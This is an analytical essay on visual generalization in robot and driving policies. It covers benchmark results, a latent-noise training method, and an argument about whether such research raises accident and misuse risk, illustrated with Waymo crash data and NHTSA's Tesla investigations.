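# Visual generalization in autonomous control: misuse and safety concerns

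## The claim and the argument behind it

Visual generalization is the ability of a camera-guided machine, such as a robot arm, car or drone, to keep working when the scene looks different from the scenes it learned from. Machines that learn from images tend to rely on incidental details in those images, such as the colour of a wall or the direction of the light, and researchers in robotics and machine learning have spent years trying to remove that dependence. Some of them warn in their papers that this progress could make autonomous systems more capable, with consequences for safety and misuse.

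*Physically-Based Lighting Generation for Robotic Manipulation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a failure that research on visual generalization is trying to fix. The researchers trained a laboratory robot arm on 200 human demonstrations of each of two tasks, all under white light. One task was to pick up a plastic pear and put it on a plate, and the other was to grasp a square nut by its handle and fit it to a peg. The arm relied on images from a single fixed camera. Under white light, it completed the pear task in 60% of 20 trials and the nut task in 85%. When the researchers lit the scene from the side, casting strong shadows, it never completed either task or even reached the pear or the nut. A common failure under unfamiliar lighting was to move straight to the plate or peg with nothing in the gripper.

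Dim light did much less damage, and the arm still succeeded in 50% and 55% of trials. How drastic a change looks to a person is therefore a poor guide to how much it will hurt the machine's performance. Jin and colleagues then relit some of their demonstrations by computer and retrained the arm with the extra images. Under the side light, it now reached the nut in 90% of trials and finished the task in 40%, though it still never got the pear onto the plate. The added images approximated the same lights used in the test, and the researchers leave a policy that works in any light to future work.

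Some learned robots still work when the lighting changes. Cowling (2026), in *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance*, ran four policies on a low-cost arm in a normally lit room and again in a room 11.5 times darker. The arm succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts in normal light and 19 of 40 in the darker room, though with so few trials a real drop of ten percentage points remains possible. The cameras most likely explain the similar results, because both adjusted their exposure automatically and the front camera's picture came out only 3% darker. In *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for general-purpose robot policies, success stayed between 90 and 100% across changes in shadow and colour temperature and 500-fold changes in light intensity. Success there often did depend on keeping the camera on the robot's wrist close to its usual position.

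### Terms

A *policy* is the learned rule an autonomous system uses to turn what it observes into an action. For the arm with the pear, the observation is a camera image and the action is a movement. A *visual shift* is a change in how a scene looks between training and use, while the task and the physics stay the same.

*KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on a two-dimensional platform game, formalizes this. The state *s* describes where everything in the world is. A rendering process turns *s* into an image *o*, and the policy π(*a* | *o*) gives the probability of each action *a* given that image. A visual shift changes only the rendering. The effects of each action and the reward for success stay the same, so any loss of performance must come from how the policy responds to the new images. This loss, called the *generalization gap*, is performance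 under training conditions minus performance under shifted conditions. For the arm under side light, it was 60 percentage points on the pear and 85 on the nut. Cowling's darkened room, by contrast, involved almost no visual shift, because the image barely changed.

Visual generalization concerns incidental changes, such as the side light in the arm example. It differs from *adversarial robustness*, which is resistance to inputs deliberately designed to make the system fail.

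An *operating domain* is the places, weather, light and traffic that a system's makers designed it for, or that a regulator has approved it for. A warehouse robot's domain might be one building with the lights on. A self-driving taxi's might be certain streets of one city, by day and night, but not in snow. A policy that generalizes better gives its operator a reason to widen the domain, and much of what follows depends on that step.

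*Accident risk* is the risk that a system causes unintended harm while being used as intended. In October 2024 NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), over four crashes in sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions. In one of them the car struck and killed a pedestrian. NHTSA had upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis by July 2026, when the case was still open. Its letter to Tesla that month, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), concerns the possibility that FSD fails to detect poor visibility and to alert the driver in time. An investigation is not a finding of fault, but the crashes illustrate accident risk because nobody intended the harm and the cars were being used for ordinary transport.

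*Misuse* is using a system or method to cause wrongful harm. The harm can come from a system that works perfectly. Military use is not automatically misuse, since armed forces can use weapons lawfully.

*Dual-use* describes things that have both beneficial and harmful uses. Export law defines the term more narrowly, as having both civilian and military uses. The military use is not always the harmful one, since an army can use a camera drone to look for earthquake survivors and a civilian can do harm with it. In *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, Righetti and Boulanin (2026) argue that the openness of robotics makes its dual-use risks worse. Free access to papers, software and hardware designs speeds up legitimate work but also lowers the barriers for states and non-state actors who want robots for military or harmful ends. They add that robotics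 has no specific regulation for these risks and little guidance, unlike the fields behind chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

### What researchers have said

The statement in KAGE-Bench comes just before the references. Cherepanov and colleagues expect no immediate harm from releasing a test environment. They add that better generalization, like most advances in robust perception and control, could make autonomous systems more capable, and that these systems might find "downstream applications with safety and misuse considerations". They name no specific application, and they hope the benchmark will also help others find failures early and build safer systems. The benchmark is a game in which a small figure runs and jumps to the right, so the warning is about what other people may eventually build with methods tested on it.

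*STARWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2026) is more specific. It presents a world model, a learned simulator in which a policy can practise. The model learns to focus on the parts of the image that the machine's own actions affect and to ignore a distracting video playing in the background. The paper's appendix on broader impacts says that gains in robustness to distraction "apply equally" to harmful uses, such as autonomous weapons systems, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The appendix identifies no "specific harms unique to this work" beyond those of research on learning control from images in general.

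That last remark is about *marginal contribution*, or how much one piece of research adds to what users, including harmful ones, could do without it. The researchers concede that the field may contribute to weapons but deny that their paper adds anything particular. In the paper's checklist, they state that they are releasing nothing with foreseeable misuse potential, because the code only trains models on simulated tasks. The two answers are consistent if one separates the code from the idea, which could be applied outside simulation.

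The NeurIPS checklist also distinguishes between harm from a technology that works correctly in its intended use, harm from one that gives wrong results in its intended use, and harm from misuse. When an army lawfully uses an autonomous weapon and it hits its intended target, the harm falls into the first category. It is not an accident or, on the definition above, misuse. A warning about "safety and misuse" can therefore fail to cover the example that the STARWM paper gives.

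Two years earlier, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2024) had answered the question about societal impact in *Focus On What Matters* by stating that their work has none. Yet they claim robustness "in real-world applications" in their abstract, and begin their introduction with the difficulty of deploying such systems under changing light, viewpoints and backgrounds. It is hard to see how a method could matter for real robots and have no effect on society, good or bad. They most likely took the question to be about direct and specific harm, and saw none.

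The 2024 method and STARWM are technically similar. Both separate the part of the image that matters for the task from the part that does not, and the later paper discusses the earlier one as related work. Yet one team reports no societal impact and the other mentions autonomous weapons. The methods' capabilities cannot explain much of that difference, which seems to come from what each team counted as an impact. Three papers are too few to show which answer is typical of the field.

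### The argument in five premises

None of these researchers sets out an argument. Cherepanov and colleagues come closest, in a sentence that combines claims about technology and markets with an implied claim about duty. Spelled out, the reasoning would be roughly as follows.

1. Research on visual generalization improves it outside the laboratory.
2. Visual failure is what holds back the deployment of autonomous systems.
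3. Wider deployment can raise accident risk.
4. The same gains reach people who would misuse them.
5. Researchers should therefore weigh these consequences.

The fifth line is the conclusion, and two arguments support it. The first concerns deployment and accidents, and uses premises 1, 2 and 3. The second concerns misuse and needs only premises 1 and 4, because someone who wants to do harm with a drone doesn't have to wait for a market in drones. Showing that wider deployment makes the roads safer would therefore not address the concern about misuse. Both arguments depend on premise 1, so both fail if it is false.

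Premise 1 is true only if gains measured in a game or a simulator carry over to real cameras in real places. The shifts that researchers test must resemble those that occur in real use, and the people who build machines must adopt the methods. The research would also have added little if builders could get the same robustness from more training data or from a camera that corrects its own exposure. A benchmark measures policies without improving them, so it would contribute only if other researchers used the measurements to make something better.

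Premise 2, that visual failure holds deployment back, has explicit support from the field. Cherepanov and colleagues call the brittleness of image-based policies a "fundamental obstacle to real-world deployment". But for the argument to hold, removing that obstacle must also lead operators to deploy machines they now keep back, or to use them in more places. The robot arm shows why this is a stronger claim. Even in the white light it was trained in, it failed the pear task four times in ten, and a factory that rejected it for that reason would still reject it if it failed just as often in every light. Cost, law and liability might also determine whether operators deploy a machine. The Tesla crashes raise the opposite possibility, that companies deploy systems before anyone has solved the visual problem. Where that has happened, better vision might change how often the machines crash without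 changing how many are in use.

Premise 3 is almost impossible to deny because it is worded with "can". To support the argument, it has to be the stronger claim that wider deployment does raise accident risk, at least in some identifiable settings. Expected accidents are the number of hours (or miles) of use multiplied by the accident rate per hour (or mile). Better visual generalization should lower the rate in conditions that used to cause failures, while wider deployment raises the hours. If the rate halves, accidents rise by 50% when the hours triple, but fall by 25% when the hours rise by only 50%. Whether the premise holds therefore depends on which quantity changes by the larger factor, and on whether the added hours are in harder conditions than before. It also depends on what the autonomous system is compared with, because an autonomous car that has an accident may have replaced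 a human driver who would have had one too.

Premise 4 requires that the wrong people can use the gains and would find them useful. Access looks easier to establish, since the KAGE-Bench code comes with the paper, the code for STARWM and for the 2024 method is online, and Jin and colleagues promise to release theirs. This is the openness that worries Righetti and Boulanin. To be useful, a method that helps a simulated figure ignore a background video must also help a different machine, with different sensors, at a task its inventors never tried. Visual failure must also be a current obstacle for the people in question, and they must lack an equally good alternative, such as a human pilot watching a screen. Finally, the use must be wrongful to count as misuse, so an objection to autonomous weapons in lawful hands needs a separate argument.

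Premise 5 is about what researchers ought to do, so evidence about crashes or drones cannot settle it alone. It also depends on a moral principle, for instance that a person who can foresee contributing to harm has some reason to take it into account. And researchers must be able to act on what they find, by choosing another problem, publishing differently or building in a safeguard, without losing more in benefits than the reduction in harm would justify. STARWM's reply, that the paper adds no harm of its own, is aimed at this premise. If the reply is sound, it excuses that paper, but it would also excuse every other paper in the field, however much they contributed to harm together. A defender of premise 5 therefore has to say whether researchers should weigh the consequences of the paper or of the field. The premise requires only that they weigh these consequences, and they could do that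 carefully and still publish everything.

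## What visual generalization is and how far it has improved

Premise 1 is that research on visual generalization improves it outside the laboratory. Testing this premise requires a definition of visual generalization precise enough to distinguish failures of vision from other failures, and evidence on whether gains in simulators also appear on real machines.

### One task, many appearances

Cherepanov and colleagues start from an ordinary control problem with a set of states *S* and a set of actions *A*. A transition rule *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) gives the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′, and a function *r*(*s*, *a*) gives the reward. In their platform game, the state includes the figure's position and the terrain. The actions combine moving left, moving right and jumping. The reward increases when the figure reaches new ground and decreases when it jumps or stands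 still.

They then add a visual configuration ξ, which fixes how the game looks: its background, its lighting, the colour of its platforms. A rendering rule *O*(*o* | *s*; ξ) gives the probability of each image *o* when the game is in state *s*. Each ξ makes a separate decision problem, because the policy receives different images, but every problem in the family shares the same *S*, *A*, *P* and *r*. The performance of a policy π under ξ is its expected total reward,

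*J*(π; ξ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ],

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Averaging over the training configurations gives *J*(train), averaging over the test configurations gives *J*(eval), and the generalization gap becomes

Δ(π) = *J*(train) − *J*(eval).

A success rate can replace *J*. A policy that fails everywhere has no gap between *J*(train) and *J*(eval), so both values matter as well as the difference.

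A policy of this sort responds to images and never sees the state. One can still ask how likely it is to take each action in a given state, by averaging over the images that the renderer might produce there:

*b*(*a* | *s*; ξ) = Σₒ π(*a* | *o*) *O*(*o* | *s*; ξ).

Suppose the figure stands at the edge of a cliff, and the policy jumps with probability 0.95 when the background is black and 0.30 when it is purple. If the configuration picks one of the two backgrounds at random, the figure jumps with probability 0.625. Cherepanov and colleagues prove that π, playing from images under ξ, produces exactly the same distribution of states and actions as *b* would with direct access to the state. This holds because an image can affect the future only through the action the policy takes in response.

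Changing the background is therefore equivalent to replacing one policy with another in the same environment, and the gap is the difference between the two policies' scores. The result is exact only for policies that use the current image alone. If a policy also uses earlier images, its action in a given state depends on the images it received before reaching that state, so no single *b*(*a* | *s*; ξ) describes its behavior.

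Other kinds of generalization involve changes to the problem itself. *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the KAGE-Bench team, describes three: a policy may meet new starting positions and layouts, new physics (such as a different friction or mass), or new goals. A robot that has to lift a heavier pear faces a change in *P*, and one told to put the pear in a drawer faces a change in *r*. Moving the camera, as in *RoboLab*, is a visual shift because only the robot's view of the world changes. In a real kitchen, visual shifts and these other changes tend to occur together.

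Adversarial robustness also differs because it concerns the lowest *J* an adversary can cause by choosing the appearance, whereas *J*(eval) is an average over appearances that arise without regard to the policy. A policy with a high average can still perform very badly in the worst case. Zelezetsky and colleagues therefore exclude deliberately constructed images from their claims about their method.

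### How large the gaps are in KAGE-Bench

KAGE-Bench consists of 34 pairs of configurations. In each pair, one visual parameter differs between training and evaluation. For every pair, Cherepanov and colleagues trained a small image-processing network ten times from different random seeds, using PPO, a standard trial-and-error learning algorithm. Each run lasted 25 million steps, and at regular intervals they tested the network on 128 episodes in each configuration. An episode was a success if the figure covered 490 units of distance, nearly the whole course. The averages for the six groups of shifts were as follows.

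| What changes | Pairs | Success in training conditions | Success after the shift | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image filters (brightness, hue, noise and others) | 9 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| Colour of the platforms | 1 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Background | 10 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Distracting figures and shapes | 6 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Appearance of the player's figure | 5 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.16 |

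Removing all colour from the image reduced the success rate from 1.00 to 0.02, though a person would find the task barely harder. A policy that ignores the image and always presses right and jump succeeds in 59% of episodes, though it incurs heavy penalties. The trained policies did far worse than that under most filters, often while still moving forward, so the unfamiliar images triggered wrong actions as well as depriving the policies of information.

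These averages do not estimate how often a policy would fail in everyday use. Cherepanov and colleagues chose the pairs after a pilot study to cover a range from mild to severe, and several of the filters are extreme (one rotates every hue by 180 degrees). They warn that the ranking of shifts is specific to this game and this type of network. The figures are also generous, because the researchers recorded the highest success rate each run reached at any point in training, separately for the two configurations. They did this to learn whether a gap could be closed in principle, but an operator has to choose one version of a policy without knowing what conditions it will meet.

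Varied training images closed some of the gaps almost completely, with no change to the learning algorithm. For policies trained against a black background, success fell from 0.90 to 0.01 when the background turned purple, lime or indigo. For policies trained against red, green and blue, it fell only from 0.80 to 0.65 on the same unfamiliar colours. With pictures as backgrounds, policies trained on one picture scored 0.94 on that picture and 0.85 on another, while policies trained on three scored 0.77 and 0.78, leaving no gap. The lower success with three pictures is probably chance, since it rests on ten runs with a standard error of 0.13, and the same comparison with a different figure for the player gave 0.97 and 0.98.

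Augmentation, which alters training images to try to get the same effect, helped less. Cherepanov and colleagues tried it on eight of the hardest pairs. The version that worked best covers random patches of the image with blocks of colour. Every policy trained this way mastered the training configuration, and on seven of the eight pairs these policies outperformed the plain network after the shift. Yet success rose only from 0.06 to 0.34 with seven lookalike distractors, from 0.04 to 0.23 with four added lights, and from 0.01 to 0.03 with rotated hues. On the eighth pair, where the platforms changed colour, success fell from 0.32 to 0.04.

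Agents trained with four other popular methods never learned the game. The researchers attribute this to cropping and shifting the images, which disturbs the on-screen distances a player needs to time a jump. An augmentation helps only if it varies features that are irrelevant to the task, so someone has to know in advance which features those are.

### Latent Space Perturbation, step by step

Zelezetsky and colleagues try to avoid that choice by adding variation inside the network. A policy that works from images usually has an encoder, which turns the image into a list of numbers (256 in their game experiments), and a smaller network, the policy head, which turns that list into an action. The researchers trained such a policy on a platform game of their own, froze the encoder, and recorded how its output shifted when they changed the background, added distractors or altered the player's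 figure.

The output did not move in arbitrary directions. In training it already varied mostly along a few directions, the first of which accounted for about 60% of the variance, and new appearances mainly pushed it further along these same directions. Depending on the kind of change, the ten leading directions captured between 85% and 96% of the squared shift in the average output. On this account the policy head fails because the encoder hands it values that it rarely or never met in training. The remedy is to let it meet them:

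1. At intervals during training, collect recent encoder outputs *z* and apply principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the directions *v*₁, *v*₂, … along which data vary most, with the variance λᵢ along each.
2. Choose a strength *p*ᵢ for each direction and multiply it by the standard deviation there, which gives a noise amplitude ηᵢ = *p*ᵢ√λᵢ.
3. For each training image, draw a random number εᵢ from a standard normal distribution for each direction and shift the output to *ẑ* = *z* + Σᵢ ηᵢεᵢ*v*ᵢ.
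4. Let the policy head choose its action from *ẑ* and train it in the usual way.

The noise is present only in training. In use, the policy acts on the unaltered *z*.

A small example shows the arithmetic. Suppose the encoder's output has only two numbers, and the current image gives *z* = (3, 1). The main direction is *v*₁ = (0.6, 0.8) with variance 4, and the minor one is *v*₂ = (−0.8, 0.6) with variance 0.25, so the standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. A strength of 0.9 gives noise amplitudes of 1.8 and 0.45. If the random draws are 1 and −2, the output moves 1.8 units forward along *v*₁ and 0.9 units backward along *v*₂:

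*ẑ* = (3, 1) + 1.8 × (0.6, 0.8) − 0.9 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (4.8, 1.9).

The figure in the game has not moved, so the right action is the same, and the policy head must learn to choose it from (4.8, 1.9) as well as from (3, 1). Over many draws, the noise raises the standard deviation along *v*₁ from 2 to √(4 + 3.24), or about 2.7. If a new background then pushes the output 4 units from the training average along *v*₁, the shift is about one and a half standard deviations instead of two. The policy head has also trained on more outputs in that region than it would have without the noise.

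The same direction may also carry information that the policy needs, such as where the figure is, and the noise blurs that too. In the researchers' game, performance peaked at a noise strength of about 0.9 and fell when the noise was stronger. Random noise of equal size in all 256 directions made the policy perform worse than no noise. Zelezetsky and colleagues conclude that the choice of directions explains the improvement, but the amount of noise also differed, so the comparison does not fully separate the effects of direction and amount.

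On the researchers' own game, the method raised the peak average score under shifted visuals by up to 20%. They also tested it on five games from Procgen, a collection of games with program-generated levels, and it ended with a smaller gap than standard PPO in all five. A rival method did clearly better on one of them. New Procgen levels differ in layout as well as looks, so these gains are not purely visual. When a simulated robot arm had to open a door, the average reward reached about 20 with the noise, against 13 without it. Training ran about 9% slower. The researchers report the best noise strength and schedule for each task, but an operator who did not know how the visuals would shift could not tune them as well.

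The advantage shrank when Zelezetsky and colleagues inverted all the colours, or changed the background, the distractors and the figure at once. Such changes shift the encoder's output in directions that were rare in training and that the added noise doesn't cover. This is a problem for outdoor use, because nightfall or a snowstorm changes much of the scene at once.

### Physical robots in unfamiliar places

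KAGE-Bench is a game, and Latent Space Perturbation was tested on simulated robot arms. On a physical arm, Jin and colleagues' relit images restored performance under side light on one task but not the other. Several groups have since taken robots into buildings the robots had never been in.

Most of these robots run on vision-language-action models, large networks that take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements. They usually start from a model already trained on images and text from the web. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe one with about five billion parameters from the company Physical Intelligence. They tested it in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from its training data, giving it sequences of three to six instructions for tasks such as tidying items and cleaning up spills. It followed the instructions much more successfully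 than the company's two previous models. Since π0.7 also uses several seconds of earlier images, KAGE-Bench's theorem does not strictly apply to it.

The test in homes shows that the new model performs better than its predecessor, but not how much of the gain is visual. Some of the improvement may come from understanding instructions better, which the new model was also designed to do.

Results were worse in a much larger trial, reported in *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Paid operators ran robots at 124 sites in Singapore, Malaysia and China, including offices, homes, food courts, parks and factories. In September and October 2026 they made 5,699 comparisons, each between two systems attempting the same task on the same robot. Five of the eight systems were vision-language-action models and three were general AI models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Without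 extra training for the task, no system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any category of task. Success was 31% on the tasks that operators rated easiest and 0.4% on the hardest.

The operators made up these tasks from whatever was at hand, so objects, instructions and surroundings all varied together. A robot that fails to fold an unfamiliar shirt in a dormitory may still see the shirt well. The 13% bounds what today's robots can do when an operator simply switches them on somewhere new, but it doesn't measure the visual gap.

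Nguyen and colleagues also ran 20 fixed tasks, first recording 100 demonstrations of each with the same robot in the same place as the later test. After training on these, the best model averaged 82% on a low-cost arm, 84% on a research arm and 94% on a two-armed robot. On a humanoid, no model completed any task. The fixed tasks were different from the improvised ones, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the demonstrations alone. Still, the results suggest that an operator who needs a robot to work in one known place can avoid most visual shift by recording training data there.

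*SEVO* (2026) reports something similar on a smaller scale. It combined active lighting of the scene with a new way of collecting demonstrations, and tested robots in rooms they had never visited. The furniture, wall colours and light fittings were all new, but the rooms classed as similar to the training room shared its dark floor. Rooms with floor tones outside the training data were harder. After a new policy was trained on 80 episodes recorded in a white-floored laboratory, the robot could grasp there too. *SEVO* expects that bright floors in the original data would have closed most of the gap. That matches the effect of varied backgrounds in KAGE-Bench, but the new policy's success in the room where it was trained does not prove that it would work in another.

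Researchers disagree about how well a simulator predicts such results. Nguyen and colleagues argue that differences in sensors, calibration, physics and appearance can limit its value, and that physical trials are essential. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) reports that success in simulation under shifted conditions was a very useful guide to general ability during development. Both may be right, because a simulator can help researchers choose between two versions of a policy and still be badly wrong about how often either will succeed in a real kitchen. For premise 1, helping with that choice is enough to make simulated research useful, but it does not establish how much, if at all, a 20% gain in a game would improve a robot's performance.

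### Specialised methods or more data

The company behind π0.7's gain had a large and varied collection of data, including demonstrations from many robots, videos of people and the failed attempts of earlier models. Ai and colleagues attribute the gain to combining this varied data with detailed prompts that label each example, for instance by its quality and speed. On practised tasks such as making espresso and folding laundry, removing either the labels or the robots' own past attempts made the model worse. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) extends this approach with over 100,000 hours of real-world robot trajectories. On a benchmark that changes the textures in a scene, its success rate was 15.2 percentage points higher than the strongest rival's. The models also differ in design, so that margin does not measure the effect of data alone.

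Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025) ran a more controlled comparison with simulated cars in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, keeping the learning algorithm fixed and changing only the encoder. They trained policies to drive on a highway in clear, mostly sunny weather, then tested them in cloud, fog, rain and darkness. With an encoder trained from scratch, the score fell by 79% in the milder conditions and by 87% in the severe ones. With DINOv2, a general vision model pretrained on 142 million images, it fell by 6% and 33%. Each figure is based on three training runs.

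The benefit depended on preserving what the vision model had learned in earlier training. When Jones and colleagues retrained all of its layers for driving, the policy handled milder weather but failed in the severe conditions. Across the encoders they tested, accuracy at classifying everyday photographs after retraining correlated strongly with performance under the hardest shifts. A frozen version of CLIP did much worse than DINOv2 despite being larger and trained on more images, so size alone does not explain the result. Prior training did not always help. In a table-top task, the encoder trained from scratch did better when only the objects and their positions were new, but it scored worse than random actions on a darker table.

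This is strong evidence about a source of robustness but weak evidence about real cars, because no physical vehicle was tested and the realism of the fog depends on the simulator's graphics. The Tesla crashes that NHTSA is investigating do not show how large the gap is on real roads or whether it is narrowing.

Specialised methods are still useful. *Contact-Anchored Policies* describes robots guided by the point of physical contact with an object instead of a written instruction. In new scenes and with new objects, they outperformed π0.5, one of the large general models that π0.7 later surpassed. *Look Before Acting* (2026) strengthens the visual part of a vision-language-action model and tests it with unfamiliar objects in the background and under altered light. The modified model kept a 90% success rate on the first step of a fruit-picking task with the new background and reached 100% in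 pouring a drink under new lighting, while the baseline model's performance dropped. Because the method is an addition to a large pretrained model, it builds on scale more than it competes with it.

Large models also still do much worse on unfamiliar tasks than on familiar ones. *VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 vision-language-action models on an automated benchmark. The models averaged 32.9% on familiar kinds of task and 7.2% on unfamiliar ones. One model scored 8.0% overall, despite a reported success rate of 99.1% on an older benchmark. The unfamiliar tasks required new combinations of skills as well as new visual conditions, so these figures again mix several kinds of generalization. In a separate test of robustness, the average score fell from 16.5 with one category of disturbance to 2.9 with three at once. Latent Space Perturbation also lost much of its advantage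 when changes were combined.

Xiao and colleagues then used their results to choose new training data. They retrained π0.5 on examples of a combination of disturbances that had caused trouble, and its robustness score on new scenes with that combination rose by 31.8 points. Training on a larger, existing set of single disturbances raised the score by 10.9 points. A benchmark can therefore lead to better policies if somebody uses its results to decide what data to collect. This is how KAGE-Bench could most plausibly contribute to real machines, though Xiao and colleagues showed the improvement on a benchmark, not on physical robots in unfamiliar rooms.

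In their work on Latent Space Perturbation, Zelezetsky and colleagues examined how visual shifts move the output of DINOv2, and found the pattern they had hoped for under mild and moderate changes. However, the policies they trained with added noise used small encoders of their own. Robot builders can already download a large vision model, so the method's marginal contribution depends on whether the noise would improve a policy that already uses one, which is still an open question.

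Premise 1 therefore holds for the field as a whole if "research on visual generalization" includes the work on pretrained vision and varied robot data. It has much weaker support for the kind of paper in which the warning appears. This matters for the rest of the argument because the best-supported gains come from general-purpose models and large datasets, which improve many abilities at once and which no one builds only to handle changes in lighting.

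## Whether wider deployment means more accidents

Premise 2 is that visual failure holds autonomous systems back from deployment, and premise 3 is that wider deployment can raise accident risk. Cars are the best test of both because driverless taxis already carry paying passengers in US cities, and their operators must report crashes to NHTSA.

### What limits deployment

A limit is binding if relaxing it, and nothing else, would lead operators to deploy more machines or use them in more places. Weather looks like a binding limit for Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet. Its cars could handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures by October 2025, but the company was still working on snow, according to *Creating an all-weather Driver* (Waymo, 2025). It has since moved into colder places. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026)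 reports that Waymo began opening its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, which brought it to 14 cities. A month later it started driverless tests in Detroit (Kast and Grainer, 2026, *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit*).

Denver and Detroit have snowy winters, so this sequence fits premise 2. But Waymo opened in San Diego and Tampa at the same time as in Denver, and those two cities have almost no snow. Something other than snow must have kept Waymo out of them until then.

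Snow and floods also change both the image and the transition rule *P*. Snow, for example, hides lane markings and makes the road slippery. Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended service across San Francisco, the Peninsula and the South Bay on 18 November 2026, during a storm that flooded streets. Stalled Waymo cars had caused disruption in the heavy rain that week, according to NewsTalk 600 KCOL's *Waymo Pauses San Francisco Service Due To King Tides* (2026). The company paused again from 23 November, with more rain and unusually high tides due. A clear view of a flooded street may not show how deep the water is, so a policy that ignored every change in appearance would not necessarily have kept the service running.

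Regulators can narrow an operating domain however well the cars see. The day before the storm, Focal News reports, California barred Waymo's fleet from the state's freeways after a series of safety incidents. The law has so far been less of an obstacle to Tesla's Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla began commercial trips with a few of them in Austin on 3 September 2026, having certified that they meet federal safety standards. NHTSA opened an audit of that certification the same day. In *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), NHTSA puts the number of vehicles at about 1,000 and says it is examining how far Tesla relied on treating some of the standards as inapplicable. If the agency rejects the certification, Tesla will not be able to return the cars to the road by improving their vision.

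A lack of public trust does not seem to have limited deployment in Waymo's three new cities, where tens of thousands of people had signed up before the company gradually let riders in. But people who join a waiting list are keener than the average resident, and a city can turn against a service that many of its residents want to use.

Cost may limit deployment more than weather does, and better visual generalization could lower it. Waymo's cars carry radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) as well as cameras, so they do not depend on the camera image alone when the light is poor. This extra hardware can substitute for visual generalization. But if policies that use only cameras became reliable enough, operators could leave out the other sensors and build cheaper cars. Visual generalization would then increase deployment even where weather had never been a problem.

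Tesla, which took the camera-only route in 2021, is the clearest counterexample to premise 2. Its FSD software was on an estimated 3.2 million US vehicles in March 2026, while NHTSA's investigation was still open. Visual failure did not prevent that deployment because Tesla sells FSD as a system that a human driver must supervise. Premise 2 is more plausible for machines that work without a supervisor, and for the edges of their operating domains. Even there, vision is one of several limits, and the one that holds back deployment differs from city to city.

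### Deployment multiplied by accident rate

Let *N* be the number of miles that autonomous cars drive in a year and *r* their number of crashes per mile. The expected number of crashes is

*A* = *N r*.

The worry behind premise 3 is that *N* depends on *r*, because operators deploy safer cars more widely. How strongly it depends on *r* can be expressed as an elasticity,

ε = −(d*N*/d*r*)(*r*/*N*),

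which is roughly the percentage by which deployment grows when the crash rate falls by 1%. Differentiating *A* with respect to *r* gives

d*A*/d*r* = *N* + *r*(d*N*/d*r*) = *N*(1 − ε).

This derivative is positive when ε is below 1, so total crashes fall as the crash rate falls. When ε is above 1, deployment grows fast enough that total crashes rise even as each mile gets safer.

In the two earlier cases where the rate halves, a constant ε would be about 0.58 if deployment grows by half and crashes fall by a quarter, and about 1.58 if deployment triples and crashes rise by half.

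Counting only autonomous cars' crashes leaves out the crashes human drivers would have had on the same trips. Suppose a city's residents travel 100 million miles by car each year, however many of the cars are autonomous, and human drivers crash four times per million miles. Autonomous cars cover 10 million of those miles and crash twice per million. Better vision then halves their rate to one crash per million.

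| | Autonomous miles (millions) | Autonomous crashes | Human crashes | All crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 10 | 20 | 360 | 380 |
| Rate halves, deployment grows 1.5 times | 15 | 15 | 340 | 355 |
| Rate halves, deployment triples | 30 | 30 | 280 | 310 |

The last row has the most autonomous crashes and the fewest crashes overall. Each mile that moves from a human driver to the improved machine prevents three crashes per million miles, so faster deployment is better for the city even though the machines' own record looks worse. (For simplicity, the table assigns each crash to one vehicle.)

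Not every autonomous mile replaces a human one. A cheap robotaxi may attract people who would have taken the bus or stayed at home, and it also drives empty between passengers. Let *M* be the miles that people would drive without any autonomous cars, *h* the human crash rate, and *s* the share of autonomous miles that replace human driving. Total crashes are then

*T* = *N r* + (*M* − *sN*)*h* = *Mh* + *N*(*r* − *sh*).

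Autonomous miles reduce total crashes if *r* < *sh*, where *r* and *h* are the autonomous and human crash rates per mile and *s* is the share of autonomous miles that replace human driving. If *r* is 1 and *h* is 4, total crashes fall when more than a quarter of autonomous miles replace human driving. If a machine does something nobody did before, such as patrolling an empty car park at night, *s* is zero and every accident adds to the total.

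Premise 3 can therefore be true of the machines' own accidents but false of accidents in general. A road-safety agency has reason to care most about the total, *T*. But someone injured by a driverless car might not have been hurt if humans had still been driving, and a fall in the total is no comfort to them.

### Waymo's crash record

The most extensive data come from Waymo, which regularly updates a published comparison with human drivers. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company estimates that they had 82% fewer crashes with a reported injury, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

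| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
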